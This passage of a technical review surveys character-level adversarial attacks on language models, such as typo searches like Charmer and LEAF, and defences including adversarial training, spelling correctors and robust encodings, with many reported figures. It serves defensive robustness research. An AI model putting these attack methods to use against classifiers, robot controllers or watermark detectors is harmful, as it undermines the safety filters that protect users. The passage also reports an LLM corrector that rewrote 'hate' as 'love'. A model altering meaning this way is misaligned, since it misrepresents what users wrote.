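4. At each of these positions, try every character in the alphabet, and try deleting the letter there.
5. Keep the variant with the highest loss. Stop if the model now gives the wrong label. Otherwise, repeat from step 2 with this variant until the allowed number of edits runs out.

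The loss here is the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the correct label, so it is positive when the attack succeeds.

Film reviews in the SST-2 dataset have about 214 positions on average and use an alphabet of 55 characters. Finding one edit therefore takes about 214 + 20 × 56 = 1,334 model runs, compared with roughly 12,000 for trying every possible edit. Testing more than 20 positions barely raised the attack's success rate, while choosing 20 positions at random lowered it a lot. Because Charmer chooses one edit before searching for the next, it can miss two edits that only work together.

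### The TRADES loss

A model that trains only on attacked text may get worse at reading ordinary text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore used TRADES, a loss function that other researchers proposed in 2019. Its usual form is

L(f(x), y) + β × max over x′ in B(x) of KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′)).

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean text. In the second, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the model's label probabilities differ between the clean text and the attacked one, and is zero if they are identical. The second term only penalizes the model for changing its answer and doesn't use the correct label. The number β sets how much this consistency matters relative to clean accuracy.

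Suppose model 1 gives a positive review a 90% probability of being positive, but only 40% after the worst typo. Model 2 gives 70% in both cases. Model 1 has a clean loss of 0.11 and a divergence of 0.55, while model 2 has a clean loss of 0.36 and a divergence of zero. With β = 0.2, model 1 has the lower total loss, at 0.22 against 0.36, but with β = 1, model 2 has the lower total, at 0.36 against 0.66. A high β thus favors models that are less confident but whose predictions are harder to flip, and these models may misclassify some borderline clean texts.

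### Two very different results for BERT

Pruthi and colleagues tried adversarial training in 2019 without TRADES. They started from a trained BERT film review classifier, attacked it, and trained it further on a random selection of the misspelled reviews that it got wrong. Then they attacked the updated model and added new examples, repeating this until accuracy under attack stopped improving on held-out reviews. Clean accuracy fell only from 90.3% to 89.6%, but the gains under attack were small too:

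| The attacker may only | One edit, before → after | Two edits, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Swap letters | 64.1% → 69.2% | 47.4% → 52.9% |
| Delete letters | 59.2% → 63.6% | 39.9% → 40.5% |
| Hit neighbouring keys | 54.3% → 60.1% | 34.9% → 36.6% |
| Insert letters | 46.2% → 50.0% | 26.4% → 22.0% |
| Do any of these | 45.8% → 47.0% | 24.6% → 20.2% |

Training helped by four to six points against any single kind of edit, but by only 1.2 points against an attacker who could choose among them. When that attacker could make two edits, it did better after this training than before it. As with random typos, the training did not help with newly misspelled words.

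In 2024, Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT on SST-2 with TRADES and used Charmer, limited to one edit, for the inner search. They trained five models from different random starting points and averaged the results. One edit now succeeded on 20.3% of the correctly classified reviews instead of 64.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 87.2%. To compare this with the 2019 result, multiply clean accuracy by the share of attacks that fail:

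- Ordinary training: 92.4% × (1 − 0.640) ≈ 33%
- Training against Charmer: 87.2% × (1 − 0.203) ≈ 69%

Accuracy under attack doubled, but clean accuracy fell by five points. The two models are right equally often if about one review in eight comes from such an attacker. If attacks are rarer than that, the ordinary model makes fewer mistakes.

An easier test can't explain why the 2024 result is so much better. Charmer could edit anywhere, including the spaces and the first and last letters of words, and it left the undefended model with only 33% accuracy, against 45.8% in the 2019 test. The difference more likely comes from the training:

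- **Fresh attacks.** Charmer searched against the model's current weights throughout training. The 2019 method attacked the model in rounds and trained on the examples it had collected.
- **The loss.** TRADES directly rewards giving the same answer before and after an edit. The 2019 method only rewarded the correct label on each misspelled review.
- **The data.** Pruthi and colleagues trained on whole sentences. The usual version of SST-2 also includes many separately labeled phrases, so the 2024 model probably saw more words under attack.

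No experiment has separated these factors. The results also differ in how exact they are. The 47.0% and the 45.8% before training are exact for their small attack surface. The 69% is an upper bound, because Charmer searched only 20 positions and the model had trained against that same attack.

The 2024 result also covers only one dataset, one small model and one edit per text, so it doesn't show how the trained model would do against an attacker with five edits. Still, Abad Rocamora and colleagues consider adversarial training more promising than spelling correctors, which Charmer defeated once it could edit freely.

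### Robustness to typos and to changed words

Attackers can also replace whole words, for example with synonyms. In the same experiments, Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT against TextGrad, an attack that substitutes words, and tested every model against both typos and TextFooler, another word-substitution attack. The accuracies under attack in this table follow from the same multiplication as above:

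| Training | Clean accuracy | Success rate, one typo | Accuracy, one typo | Success rate, changed words | Accuracy, changed words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4% | 64.0% | 33% | 95.2% | 4% |
| Against typos | 87.2% | 20.3% | 69% | 95.2% | 4% |
| Against changed words | 80.9% | 67.3% | 26% | 71.4% | 23% |

Training against typos did not protect the model against synonym swaps. This is not surprising, since a typo breaks a word into odd fragments, while a synonym is an ordinary word the model already knows.

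Training against changed words made the model slightly more vulnerable to typos. The typo attack's success rate rose from 64.0% to 67.3%, which is less than the variation between the five training runs and could be chance. But accuracy under typo attack fell by seven points, more than half of it because the model became less accurate on clean reviews. Accuracy on clean reviews and on reviews with typos also declined during training, after rising for about 400 steps, while accuracy on reviews with changed words kept improving.

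As with random noise, some edits change a sentence's meaning, so its original label may no longer be correct. This probably contributes to the loss of clean accuracy. The TextGrad paper reported that 56.5% of its attacks changed the meaning of the sentence. Training a model to give the same answer for two sentences with different meanings teaches it to ignore differences that matter. A single typo rarely changes the meaning, which may be why training against typos reduces clean accuracy less.

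### A faster search for larger models

Charmer is too slow for training large models because the number of model runs it needs grows with the length of the text. This also makes it awkward to attack a whole batch at once. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) introduced a faster method called LEAF. It tries a space at each of 50 random positions and keeps the most harmful one, then tries 50 random characters there and again keeps the most harmful. Each edit to a text takes 100 model runs, however long the text is.

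They used it on CLIP, a family of models that turn images and captions into vectors, so that an image and its caption end up close together. LEAF trains only the part that reads text. Its objective needs no labels:

min over θ of the average over x of [ max over x′ in B(x) of ‖f₀(x) − f(x′)‖² ]

Here f₀ is the original text encoder and f is the one being trained. The new encoder must give a misspelled caption nearly the same vector that the original gave the correct caption. Programs that rely on CLIP's vectors, such as image generators, can then use the new encoder without being retrained.

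In a short test on a small CLIP model, Charmer took 118 seconds to attack a batch of 128 texts, and LEAF took 3.2 seconds. The model trained with LEAF was nearly as accurate under attack, classifying 59.8% of news articles correctly, compared with 60.2% for the one trained with Charmer. The full training runs used 80,000 captions 30 times each. At these speeds, the search alone would take about 26 days with Charmer and 17 hours with LEAF.

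LEAF also allows a clean comparison of random and chosen edits, because trying only one position and one character makes the edit random. Training on random edits raised accuracy under attack by 9.9 points, and training with the full search raised it by 18.7, so the search provided almost half of the gain. Random typos helped more here than in the experiments of Pruthi and colleagues, perhaps because the model saw new typos on each of the 30 passes and had to reproduce an entire vector, not just a label.

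The benefit held for larger CLIP models. They classified news by comparing each article's vector with those of images representing the four topics, and all the models in this table used image encoders that were already robust to altered images:

| Model | Clean accuracy, before → after | Accuracy under one edit, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 78.7% → 78.0% | 44.5% → 63.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | 70.7% → 72.3% | 37.5% → 53.3% |
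| ViT-g/14 | 66.4% → 66.7% | 32.9% → 46.3% |

The ViT-L/14 model was trained with only one edit per caption, but it was more robust than the original against up to five edits. The original's accuracy was close to zero with four or more edits.

Accuracy on unaltered text fell in other tasks. When the ViT-g/14 model searched for the image matching an unaltered caption, it ranked the correct image first 56.0% of the time, compared with 60.6% for a standard CLIP model. With two harmful edits in the caption, it ranked the correct image first 48.7% of the time, compared with 37.5% for the standard model. These figures also include the effect of making the image encoder robust.

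The model's accuracy also depended on which edits the search could make. Changing one letter can turn "cat" into "car", and a caption about a car should not have the same vector as one about a cat. When the search allowed such edits, the ViT-L/14 model's accuracy at recognizing objects in images fell from 74.7% to 65.5%. When LEAF ruled out edits that create new English words, accuracy fell only to 72.6%.

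Abad Rocamora and colleagues did not test LEAF against whole-word changes. All these encoders are also far smaller than current large language models, which usually write answers instead of choosing among a few labels. Adversarial training for those larger models would therefore also need a different measure of what counts as a harmful change.

### Phishing detectors

People who send phishing emails have a reason to evade filters. In *Every Character Counts*, Chiper and Ionescu (2025) trained three small character-level phishing detectors that can run on a laptop. They attacked the detectors with DeepWordBug, an older method that picks important words and puts random typos in them. For adversarial training, they added altered copies of 40% of the phishing emails to the training set.

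The best detector, CharGRU, classified 97.7% of emails correctly before the attack and 96.0% when the attack could alter a tenth of the characters in phishing emails. After adversarial training, it reached 98.6% on the altered test set. All three detectors did better on altered emails after this training than they had on clean emails before it.

This result is suspiciously good because the attack altered only phishing emails, so the detectors may have learned to treat heavy misspelling as a sign of phishing. That would help against this attack but could also make them flag legitimate emails from people who type badly. Chiper and Ionescu don't report accuracy on unaltered emails after adversarial training, so we cannot rule this out. They also did not test an attacker who adapts to the retrained detector, for example by making one or two well-chosen edits instead of altering every tenth character.

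## Correcting the spelling before the model reads the text

A word recognizer can correct typos before a classifier reads the text, so the classifier doesn't have to be trained to handle them. The recognizer takes the possibly misspelled sentence and outputs a corrected one, which the classifier then labels. If an attacker writes "beuatiful" in a positive review, the recognizer changes it back to "beautiful" and the classifier still labels the review positive.

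One recognizer can serve many tasks, because its output is ordinary text that any language program can read. Training it takes no labeled examples, because the trainer misspells clean sentences at random and teaches the recognizer to output the original words. Bitton, Evtimov and Pavlova (2022), in *Adversarial Text Normalization*, recommend a reusable front end of this kind because retraining a model takes time and computing power. They tested theirs on detecting hate speech and on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

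### The semi-character network

The best-studied recognizer of this kind is a small neural network that Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues (2016), in *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via Semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network*, modeled on human reading. People can read a word with jumbled inner letters fairly easily if the first and last letters are in place. The network therefore represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and a count of the letters in between, ignoring their order:

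| Input | First letter | Inner letters, in any order | Last letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| beautiful | b | a, e, f, i, t, u, u | l |
| beuatiful (inner swap) | b | a, e, f, i, t, u, u | l |
| beutiful (deletion) | b | e, f, i, t, u, u | l |
| beauxtiful (insertion) | b | a, e, f, i, t, u, u, x | l |
| beaitiful (keyboard slip) | b | a, e, f, i, i, t, u | l |
| ebautiful (swap at the start) | e | a, b, f, i, t, u, u | l |

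The first two rows are identical, so the network gives the same output for "beuatiful" as for "beautiful" in the same sentence. This holds for any reordering of the inner letters, without any training. The other edits change the representation, and the network can only learn from examples which word each misspelling probably came from.

The network reads the sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. From this summary and the letters of the current word, it computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary and outputs the most probable one. It needs the context because some words share a representation. For example, "trail" and "trial" have the same first and last letters and the same inner letters in a different order. Most of the network's mistakes on jumbled words involved such pairs or capital letters.

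Sakaguchi and colleagues damaged every word of four or more letters in a test set and compared the network with Enchant, a common spell-checker. They trained the network on the same kinds of damage:

| Damage to each word | Enchant | Semi-character network |
|---|---|---|
| Inner letters jumbled | 57.2% | 99.0% |
| One inner letter deleted | 37.0% | 85.7% |
| One inner letter inserted | 88.5% | 96.7% |

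Deletions are the hardest typos to correct because they remove information. "Place" without its "l" is "pace", which is also a real word, and "mss" could be "mess", "mass" or "miss". A version of the network that takes up only 2 megabytes still recognized 98.5% of the jumbled words.

### Three fallbacks for unknown words

These figures cover only words in the network's vocabulary of 10,000. Real text also contains names and rare words, for which the network outputs an "unknown" marker. Pruthi and colleagues point out that such words give attackers an opening, and they compared three ways to handle them:

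- **Pass-through:** leave the word as it is, including any misspelling.
- **Neutral word:** replace it with a word that carries no sentiment, such as "a".
- **Background model:** ask a second recognizer with a larger vocabulary.

The main recognizer learned from 8,544 film reviews. The background model learned from 54,000 others and has a vocabulary of about 78,000 words. Combining the two works better than using either alone. When every longer word contained a random typo, the main recognizer got 10.2% of all words wrong if it left unknown words unchanged, and 10.6% if it replaced them with a neutral word. The background model alone got 8.7% wrong. Using the main recognizer first and the background model only for unknown words cut the error rate to 6.9%.

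### Sensitivity

An attacker doesn't need the recognizer to make many mistakes, only one that changes the classifier's answer. Every different output that the attacker can produce is another chance to find one. Pruthi and colleagues therefore also measured sensitivity, the share of distinct outputs that misspellings of the same text can produce:

sensitivity = average over sentences of (number of distinct classifier inputs ÷ number of misspelled variants)

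If an attacker can misspell a sentence in 10 ways and the recognizer turns these into 3 different sentences, the sensitivity is 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3. If all 10 gave the same sentence, it would be 0.1, the lowest possible value for 10 variants.

Because of this minimum, sensitivities for different kinds of edit are not comparable. "Beautiful" has six possible swaps of neighbouring inner letters, so even a recognizer that gives the same output for all six has a sensitivity of 1 ÷ 6, or about 17%. There are about 200 ways to insert a letter, so the minimum for insertions is about 0.5%. With the neutral word, the measured averages were 17.5% for swaps and 0.8% for insertions, close to what one would expect if almost all variants of a word gave the same output.

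Sensitivity also depends on the classifier. If the corrector passes misspellings through unchanged, an attacker has few options against a word-level classifier, which maps them all to one placeholder, but many against BERT.

### Results against chosen edits

Pruthi and colleagues put each version in front of their BERT film review classifier. The attacker could edit only the inner letters of longer words and tried the edits on the whole system, corrector included. The table also includes After the Deadline, a free spell-checker that uses context:

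| Corrector | Word error rate | Sensitivity | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, one edit | Accuracy, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| After the Deadline | 11.2% | – | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Network, pass-through | 10.2% | 30.3% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Network, background model | 6.9% | 14.7% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Network, neutral word | 10.6% | 11.3% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

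All the correctors helped far more than adversarial training, which raised accuracy under one edit by only 1.2 points in the same study. The neutral-word corrector gave the best protection, raising accuracy under one edit by 29.2 points and lowering it on clean reviews by 2 points. At those rates, the defense raises overall accuracy if more than about one review in sixteen comes from an attacker who makes one edit. As the design implies, accuracy under one or two inner swaps was 88.3%, the same as on clean text.

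The most accurate recognizer, which used a background model, was less robust than the one that substituted a neutral word. The background model could turn different misspellings of a rare word into different real words, some of which might mislead the classifier. Substituting a neutral word often removes a word that mattered, but the attacker can't choose the replacement.

For BERT, the pass-through and background-model fallbacks differ by only half a point under two edits. The evidence is clearer for a word-level classifier, where pass-through made more correction mistakes than the background model but had lower sensitivity (11.3% against 13.1%) and higher accuracy under one edit (63.2% against 59.6%).

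The neutral word is a poor choice when rare words matter. Pruthi and colleagues also tested paraphrase detection, where BERT judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. With the neutral word, accuracy on clean text fell from 89.0% to 84.0% because the recognizer replaced correctly spelled names. If two sentences differ only in who did something, replacing both names with "a" removes the difference. Pass-through kept clean accuracy at 89.0% and raised accuracy under one edit from 60.0% to 84.5%, slightly above the neutral word's 82.5%. The test used only 200 examples. They also retrained the recognizer on text from the new task, so the results don't show that a recognizer trained on film reviews would work equally well elsewhere.

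The attack rules also favor this network, because they bar edits to the first and last letters, which it relies on, and limit the attacker to one or two edits. Accuracy was only 35.3% when Jones and colleagues let an attacker edit every word. Abad Rocamora and colleagues defeated such correctors by removing the restrictions on where edits can go.

### Better correctors and false corrections

Later correctors used context more. In *NeuSpell*, Jayanthi, Pruthi and Neubig (2020) give the example of "thaught", which should become "taught" in "Who thaught you calculus?" but "thought" in "I never thaught I would be awarded the fellowship". They compared ten correctors on essays by English learners containing nearly 70,000 real spelling errors.

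Spelling correctors, like translation models, did better when trained on realistic errors. In one comparison, the semi-character network fixed 64.2% of the learners' errors after training on random typos and 76.0% after training on typos based on real ones.

A corrector can also damage words that were right. Jayanthi and colleagues report both the share of misspelled words that each system fixed and the share of all words that were right afterwards, which is enough to work out the damage. The essays had 68 misspelled words per 1,000:

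| Corrector | Misspelled words fixed, of 68 | Correct words damaged, of 932 | Wrong words afterwards | Time per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JamSpell (no neural network) | 47 | 7 | 28 | 2.6 ms |
| Semi-character network | 52 | 24 | 40 | 2.8 ms |
| Semi-character network with ELMo | 53 | 5 | 20 | 16.3 ms |
| BERT | 54 | 52 | 66 | 7.1 ms |

ELMo is an older language model that gives the network more information about context. BERT fixed the most errors in this table but damaged almost as many words as it fixed, leaving nearly as many wrong words as before. On a second, smaller set of essays, BERT damaged only about 12 words per 1,000. The fix rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how a corrector affects ordinary text, which is mostly spelled correctly.

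Better spelling correction also added little robustness. Jayanthi and colleagues repeated the attacks of Pruthi and colleagues on three small classifiers, using the network with ELMo to correct the text. Replacing the original network with this one raised accuracy under one-edit attacks by 0.8 and 2.5 points for two classifiers and lowered it by 0.1 points for the third. Under two-edit attacks, the changes ranged from a 5.6-point gain to a 2-point loss.

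### Spell-checkers in front of language models

The simplest correctors replace each unknown word with a common dictionary word that is spelled similarly. Zhu and colleagues tried this with current language models. Their system flags a word if it is rare, if a small language model finds it improbable in its context, or if the tokenizer splits it into unusually many pieces. It replaces each flagged word with the most frequent word within two Levenshtein edits. They tested the three flagging signals separately and in combination.

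This restored the original word for 67.0% of the damaged words, and for 69.9% with stricter rules for flagging. The most frequent neighbour is often the wrong word. For example, "tehm" is two edits from both "them" and "the", so the rule would choose "the" because it is more common.

Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Prompting*, compared a dictionary spell-checker with a language model as the corrector. They changed or shuffled letters in questions for GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model. The language-model method first rewrites the question to remove errors and then adds an optimized instruction for solving it:

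| Input to GPT-3.5-Turbo | Simple equations | Multi-step arithmetic | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean question | 95.7% | 90.5% | 77.6% |
| Damaged question | 89.2% | 87.0% | 56.9% |
| After the dictionary spell-checker | 86.4% | 92.1% | 61.6% |
| After the language-model method | 95.3% | 95.0% | 71.3% |

The spell-checker made the simple equation problems harder. Mu and colleagues explain that it ignores context, so it can replace important words with irrelevant ones. On multi-step arithmetic, both methods scored higher than the model did on clean questions, so repaired spelling can't be the only reason for the gains. The added instruction and random variation probably contributed.

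### Language models as correctors

Current language models can correct the spelling of single words. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) prompted models for the standard form of unconventional spellings and reports that most of them got every word right. Only a small Gemma model scored below 90%. Correcting a whole prompt is harder because the corrector also has to leave the rest of the text unchanged.

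Mu and colleagues tested the rewriting step without the added instruction. Rewriting raised accuracy on simple equations from 89.2% to 94.7%, close to the 95.7% scored on clean text. On AQUA, a set of harder multiple-choice problems, it recovered only 3.1 of the 16.1 points lost to the damage.

The correction had to be a separate step. When Mu and colleagues told GPT-3.5-Turbo to correct the question and answer it in the same reply, accuracy on simple equations fell to 83.7%, which was lower than with no correction.

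Newer models often repair the text themselves as they work through a problem. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025), Qwen3-30B was given mathematics problems containing stray characters and rewrote the problem in 67.3% of its answers without being told to. Telling the model to remove the characters raised this to 99.5%. These figures don't measure how often it then solved the problem.

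Stronger models also gain less from a separate corrector. On 254 AQUA questions with damaged letters, the full method of Mu and colleagues raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 79.1% to 81.5% (six more right answers) and o1-mini's from 80.7% to 82.7% (five more), while o3-mini's fell from 84.7% to 84.3% (one fewer).

#### Changes to the meaning

Language models tend to correct too much. The best measurements come from grammar correction, which gives a model more room for unnecessary changes than spelling correction does. In *Encode Errors* (2026), only 49.2% of the changes that Qwen2.5-14B made to English learners' texts were right when the examples in its prompt were chosen at random. Choosing examples with similar errors raised this to 54.3%.

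Telling the model to be careful may not be enough. *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025) asked three GPT models to correct grammar while avoiding unnecessary changes, and they did not balance these two goals as well as expected. The prompt can also give more specific rules. *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* (2026), a study of word associations, told the model to change as little as possible and to keep correctly spelled names and foreign words. The rule about names addresses the damage to names that Pruthi and colleagues found.

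Some false corrections change what the text is about. Lee and Lee give examples from a neural Korean grammar corrector. It repaired a question with a few loose letters, but left typos that formed other valid syllables. It turned a badly damaged question about "accounting information" into a fluent question about "information". The damaged question still contained traces of the missing word, but the corrected one gives the language model no sign that a word is missing.

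A corrector that looks for deliberate attacks may change more than spelling. *ExplainableGuard* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) uses DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model that reasons step by step, to inspect each text for suspicious characters, words and sentences and then output a clean version. In one film review, the model changed "I hate the movie" to "I love the movie" because the rest of the review seemed positive, which in effect set the sentiment before the classifier received the text. Guan and colleagues count this as a successful repair, but "hate" is not a typo, and a reviewer with mixed feelings could have meant it.

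The method lowered the average attack success rate against GPT-3.5-Turbo from 37.3% to 24.2% over three tasks. The attacks included word changes and added phrases, so the figures don't measure how well the method handles typos alone. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier language-model cleaner, *Large Language Model Sentinel* (2024), gives stronger protection on some tests.

#### Cost and delay

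The method of Mu and colleagues used between 1.7 and 3 times as many tokens as asking the question directly. For questions with damaged letters, it used 1,493 tokens per question instead of 628. Nearly half of those tokens went into writing the instructions, which happens only once. Excluding that step, the method used about 795 tokens per question, 27% more than asking directly. The main model still cannot start until the corrector has finished.

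Correcting text with long step-by-step reasoning is much slower. Guan and colleagues consider their system too slow for services that must answer many users immediately, and suggest using it for offline analysis or a few important texts. Smaller models could reduce the delay. *Multi-stage Prompt Refinement for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) uses one small model to classify the errors in a prompt and others to fix them in stages, beginning with punctuation and capital letters.

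#### Limiting what the corrector can output

A program that accepts only a few commands can use a much stricter corrector. Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, attacked models that control robots through written instructions. A small change, such as "staove" for "stove", could make a robot put a bowl on a plate instead of the stove. Their comparison of defenses used one such model in simulation:

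| Step before the robot model | Attack success rate | Share of clean success kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 100% |
| Spelling correction | 31.8% | 96.9% |
| Replacement by the nearest known command | 7.4% | 94.2% |

Replacing the whole instruction with the nearest command on a fixed list worked best. This fits the findings on sensitivity, because the attacker can only produce commands on the list. The approach doesn't work for a chatbot, whose users can ask for anything.

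#### Attackers who plan for the corrector

Pruthi and colleagues searched for edits that still worked after correction, so their results cover an adaptive attacker within their narrow rules. The evidence for language-model correctors is weaker because Mu and colleagues had GPT-4o damage the questions without trying to defeat the corrector, and Guan and colleagues cleaned texts produced by attacking the undefended model. Guan and colleagues warn that attackers could learn to exploit the reasoning model's weaknesses. In a different setting, *Character-Level Perturbations Disrupt LLM Watermarks* (2025) presents an attack for removing the hidden statistical marks that identify machine-written text, designed to account for spell-checking and other cleaning steps.

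A language model that can rewrite the whole sentence may give an adaptive attacker more possible outputs than a recognizer that replaces one word at a time. Neither Mu and colleagues nor Guan and colleagues measured the sensitivity of their correctors, so their results don't show how many different outputs an attacker could force.

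## Mapping a word and its typos to one shared code

A spelling corrector has to guess which word the writer meant, so an attacker can succeed by finding misspellings for which the guess is wrong. The robust encodings of Jones and colleagues avoid this guess by replacing each word with a code that it shares with its typos. The classifier reads only the codes, so if "beautiful" and "beuatiful" have the same code, swapping the letters doesn't change the classifier's input.

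*Evaluation of Phonetic Encoding Algorithms on Transcription Datasets* (2026) traces the idea of giving several spellings one code to a 1918 patent by Robert C. Russell for matching names that sound alike. Russell's method dropped the vowels and turned the consonants into digits. Robust encodings group spellings by the typos an attacker could make rather than by sound.

### From text to codes

The defense has three steps:

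1. Sort a vocabulary of 100,000 common English words into clusters, and give each cluster a code.
2. Replace every word in the training texts by its code, and train an ordinary classifier on the result.
3. Encode each new text in the same way before classifying it.

Jones and colleagues use each cluster's most frequent word as its code. The encoded text is still a string of English words, so BERT can still benefit from its pretraining. The same codes can be used for many tasks, but each task needs a classifier trained on encoded text.

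Most typos are not in the vocabulary. An unknown string that could be a typo of one or more vocabulary words gets the code of the most frequent such word. Any other unknown string gets the placeholder that BERT normally uses for a hidden word.

The codes also make it possible to compute robust accuracy exactly. With one edit allowed inside every word, an average film review has about 10⁹⁷ variants, but the classifier receives only codes, and an attacker can reach few of them. Suppose typos can change the codes of only three words in a 20-word review, and each of those three has two possible codes. There are then 2³ = 8 possible encoded reviews, and running the classifier on all eight shows whether any permitted misspelling changes the label. Jones and colleagues counted the 0.009% of test inputs with more than 10,000 possible encodings as successful attacks.

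### Stability and fidelity

An encoding is stable if the typos of a word map to few different codes. It has fidelity if different words keep different codes, so that the classifier can still tell them apart. Either property is easy to get alone. If all words share one code, the encoding is perfectly stable, but the classifier can't tell any words apart. Giving every string its own code keeps all words distinct but offers no protection, because each typo also gets a new code.

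How much information a classifier needs depends on the task. It can treat 2 and 6 alike when deciding whether a number is even, but not when finding the remainder after dividing by 3. The codes must serve tasks their designer doesn't know in advance, so the fidelity formula penalizes merging any two words.

Write ρ(w) for the frequency of word w as a share of all words, and R(w) for the set of codes that w and its permitted typos can get. Then

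Stab = − Σ ρ(w) × |R(w)|

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The best possible value is −1, when every word can reach only one code.

For fidelity, give each word a vector v(w) with a 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere. Let μ(w) be the average vector of the words in w's cluster, weighted by their frequency. Then

Fid = − Σ ρ(w) × ‖v(w) − μ(w)‖²

This is 0 when every word has its own cluster. The weighting reflects what happens in training. If "at" and "abet" share a code, the code appears mostly in sentences with "at", so the classifier learns to treat it as "at". This does harm only in the few sentences with "abet".

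A weight γ between 0 and 1 combines the two:

Φ = γ × Fid + (1 − γ) × Stab

A higher Φ is better. Both of its terms are penalties with a minus sign, and in the paper's main description, the algorithm merges clusters when that increases Φ, although several passages describe minimizing it.

### Two ways to form the clusters

The simpler construction maximizes only stability. It builds a graph with a point for each vocabulary word and a line between any two words that share a typo. Each connected component of the graph, a group of words linked directly or through other words, becomes one cluster. Every typo of a vocabulary word then maps to that word's cluster, so stability is −1.

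The drawback is that chains of shared typos give the same code to words that nobody would confuse. "At" and "about" share no typo, but "abet" shares one with each of them, so all three get the same code.

Agglomerative clustering takes fidelity into account. It starts with every word in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger raises Φ the most, until no merger raises it.

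Take a vocabulary of just "at", with frequency 0.9, and "abet", with frequency 0.1. Inserting an "e" into "at" gives "aet", and so does deleting the "b" from "abet". If the words stay apart, "aet" gets the code of "at", the more frequent word. "At" can then reach one code and "abet" two:

Stab = −(0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) = −1.1 and Fid = 0.

If the words merge, each can reach only one code, so stability is −1.0. The cluster's average vector is (0.9, 0.1). Its squared distance from the vector of "at" is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and from that of "abet" it is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62:

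Fid = −(0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1.62) = −0.18.

| | Stability | Fidelity | Φ at γ = 0.3 | Φ at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apart | −1.1 | 0 | −0.77 | −0.55 |
| Merged | −1.0 | −0.18 | −0.754 | −0.59 |

Merging wins at γ = 0.3 and loses at γ = 0.5. The switch comes at about 0.36.

Jones and colleagues used γ = 0.3, which gave the highest robust accuracy on held-out film reviews. At that setting, two words that share typos only with each other always merge. If their frequencies are p and q, with q the smaller, merging raises stability by q and lowers fidelity by 2pq/(p + q), which is less than 2q. The change in stability therefore adds 0.7q to Φ, while the change in fidelity subtracts less than 0.6q.

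Words stay apart only in longer chains. Suppose "at" has frequency 0.60, "about" 0.35 and "abet" 0.05, with γ = 0.3:

| Clusters | Stability | Fidelity | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All apart | −1.10 | 0 | −0.770 |
| "Abet" with "at" | −1.05 | −0.092 | −0.763 |
| "Abet" with "about" | −1.05 | −0.088 | −0.761 |
| All together | −1.00 | −0.515 | −0.855 |

The algorithm merges "abet" with "about" and stops. An attacker can still give the rare word "abet" a second code, but the two common words remain distinct.

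### Results on six tasks

Jones and colleagues tested the encodings with BERT on six language tasks. They cover the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), whether two sentences or questions mean the same thing (MRPC and QQP), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI and RTE) and whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI). The table shows agglomerative clustering:

| Task | Clean accuracy, plain BERT → codes | Robust accuracy, codes | Attack accuracy, spelling corrector | Attack accuracy, plain BERT | Inputs with one reachable encoding |
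|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.8% → 83.1% | 80.7% | 53.2% | 8.7% | 65.6% |
| MRPC | 87.7% → 83.8% | 80.9% | 30.1% | 10.0% | 50.0% |
| QQP | 91.3% → 85.0% | 81.4% | 52.0% | 17.4% | 62.7% |
| MNLI | 84.6% → 69.1% | 62.8% | 23.0% | 0.7% | 35.4% |
| QNLI | 88.6% → 76.6% | 71.9% | 32.3% | 0.7% | 36.6% |
| RTE | 71.1% → 59.2% | 49.8% | 21.3% | 1.8% | 25.2% |
| Average | 86.2% → 76.1% | 71.3% | 35.3% | 6.6% | 45.9% |

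The codes are far more robust than the other two systems, and the table understates the difference. The codes' 71.3% is exact, apart from the few inputs counted as lost, while the figures for plain BERT and the corrector are upper bounds from a weak attack that tried only four random typos for each short word and only deletions for most longer ones. The codes scored 73.4% against the same attack.

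The codes lower clean accuracy by ten points overall. MNLI loses the most, at 15.5 points, and MRPC the least, at 3.9. Tasks that compare the meaning of two sentences may lose less because a word that appears in both still gets the same code. The codes achieve very little on RTE, where the encoded system scores about 50% under attack. RTE has two labels, so a classifier that always gave the same answer would be perfectly robust and score about the same.

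Averaged over the tasks, a model using the codes has a lower error rate than plain BERT if more than about one input in seven comes from an attacker who can edit every word. The spelling corrector has a smaller advantage than plain BERT on clean text, where its accuracy is 78.2%, only two points above that of the codes.

Pruthi and colleagues' corrector also comes closer to matching the codes against milder attacks. It kept 75.0% accuracy on film reviews when the attacker could make a single edit. The codes keep at least 80.7%, because they reach that accuracy even when the attacker can edit every word. But the corrector is better on clean reviews, at 89.6% against 83.1% in the tests of Jones and colleagues. On these figures, the codes make fewer mistakes overall only if attackers have made single edits to about half or more of the reviews.

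On each of the six tasks, an attacker who could alter only four words lowered accuracy as much as one who could alter every word.

#### How the two constructions compare

Connected components gave slightly lower robust accuracy than agglomerative clustering (70.0% against 71.3%) and lower clean accuracy (72.7% against 76.1%), but their accuracy fell less under attack (2.7 points against 4.8). On film reviews, raising γ steadily increased both clean accuracy and the gap between clean and robust accuracy, so robust accuracy rose and then fell.

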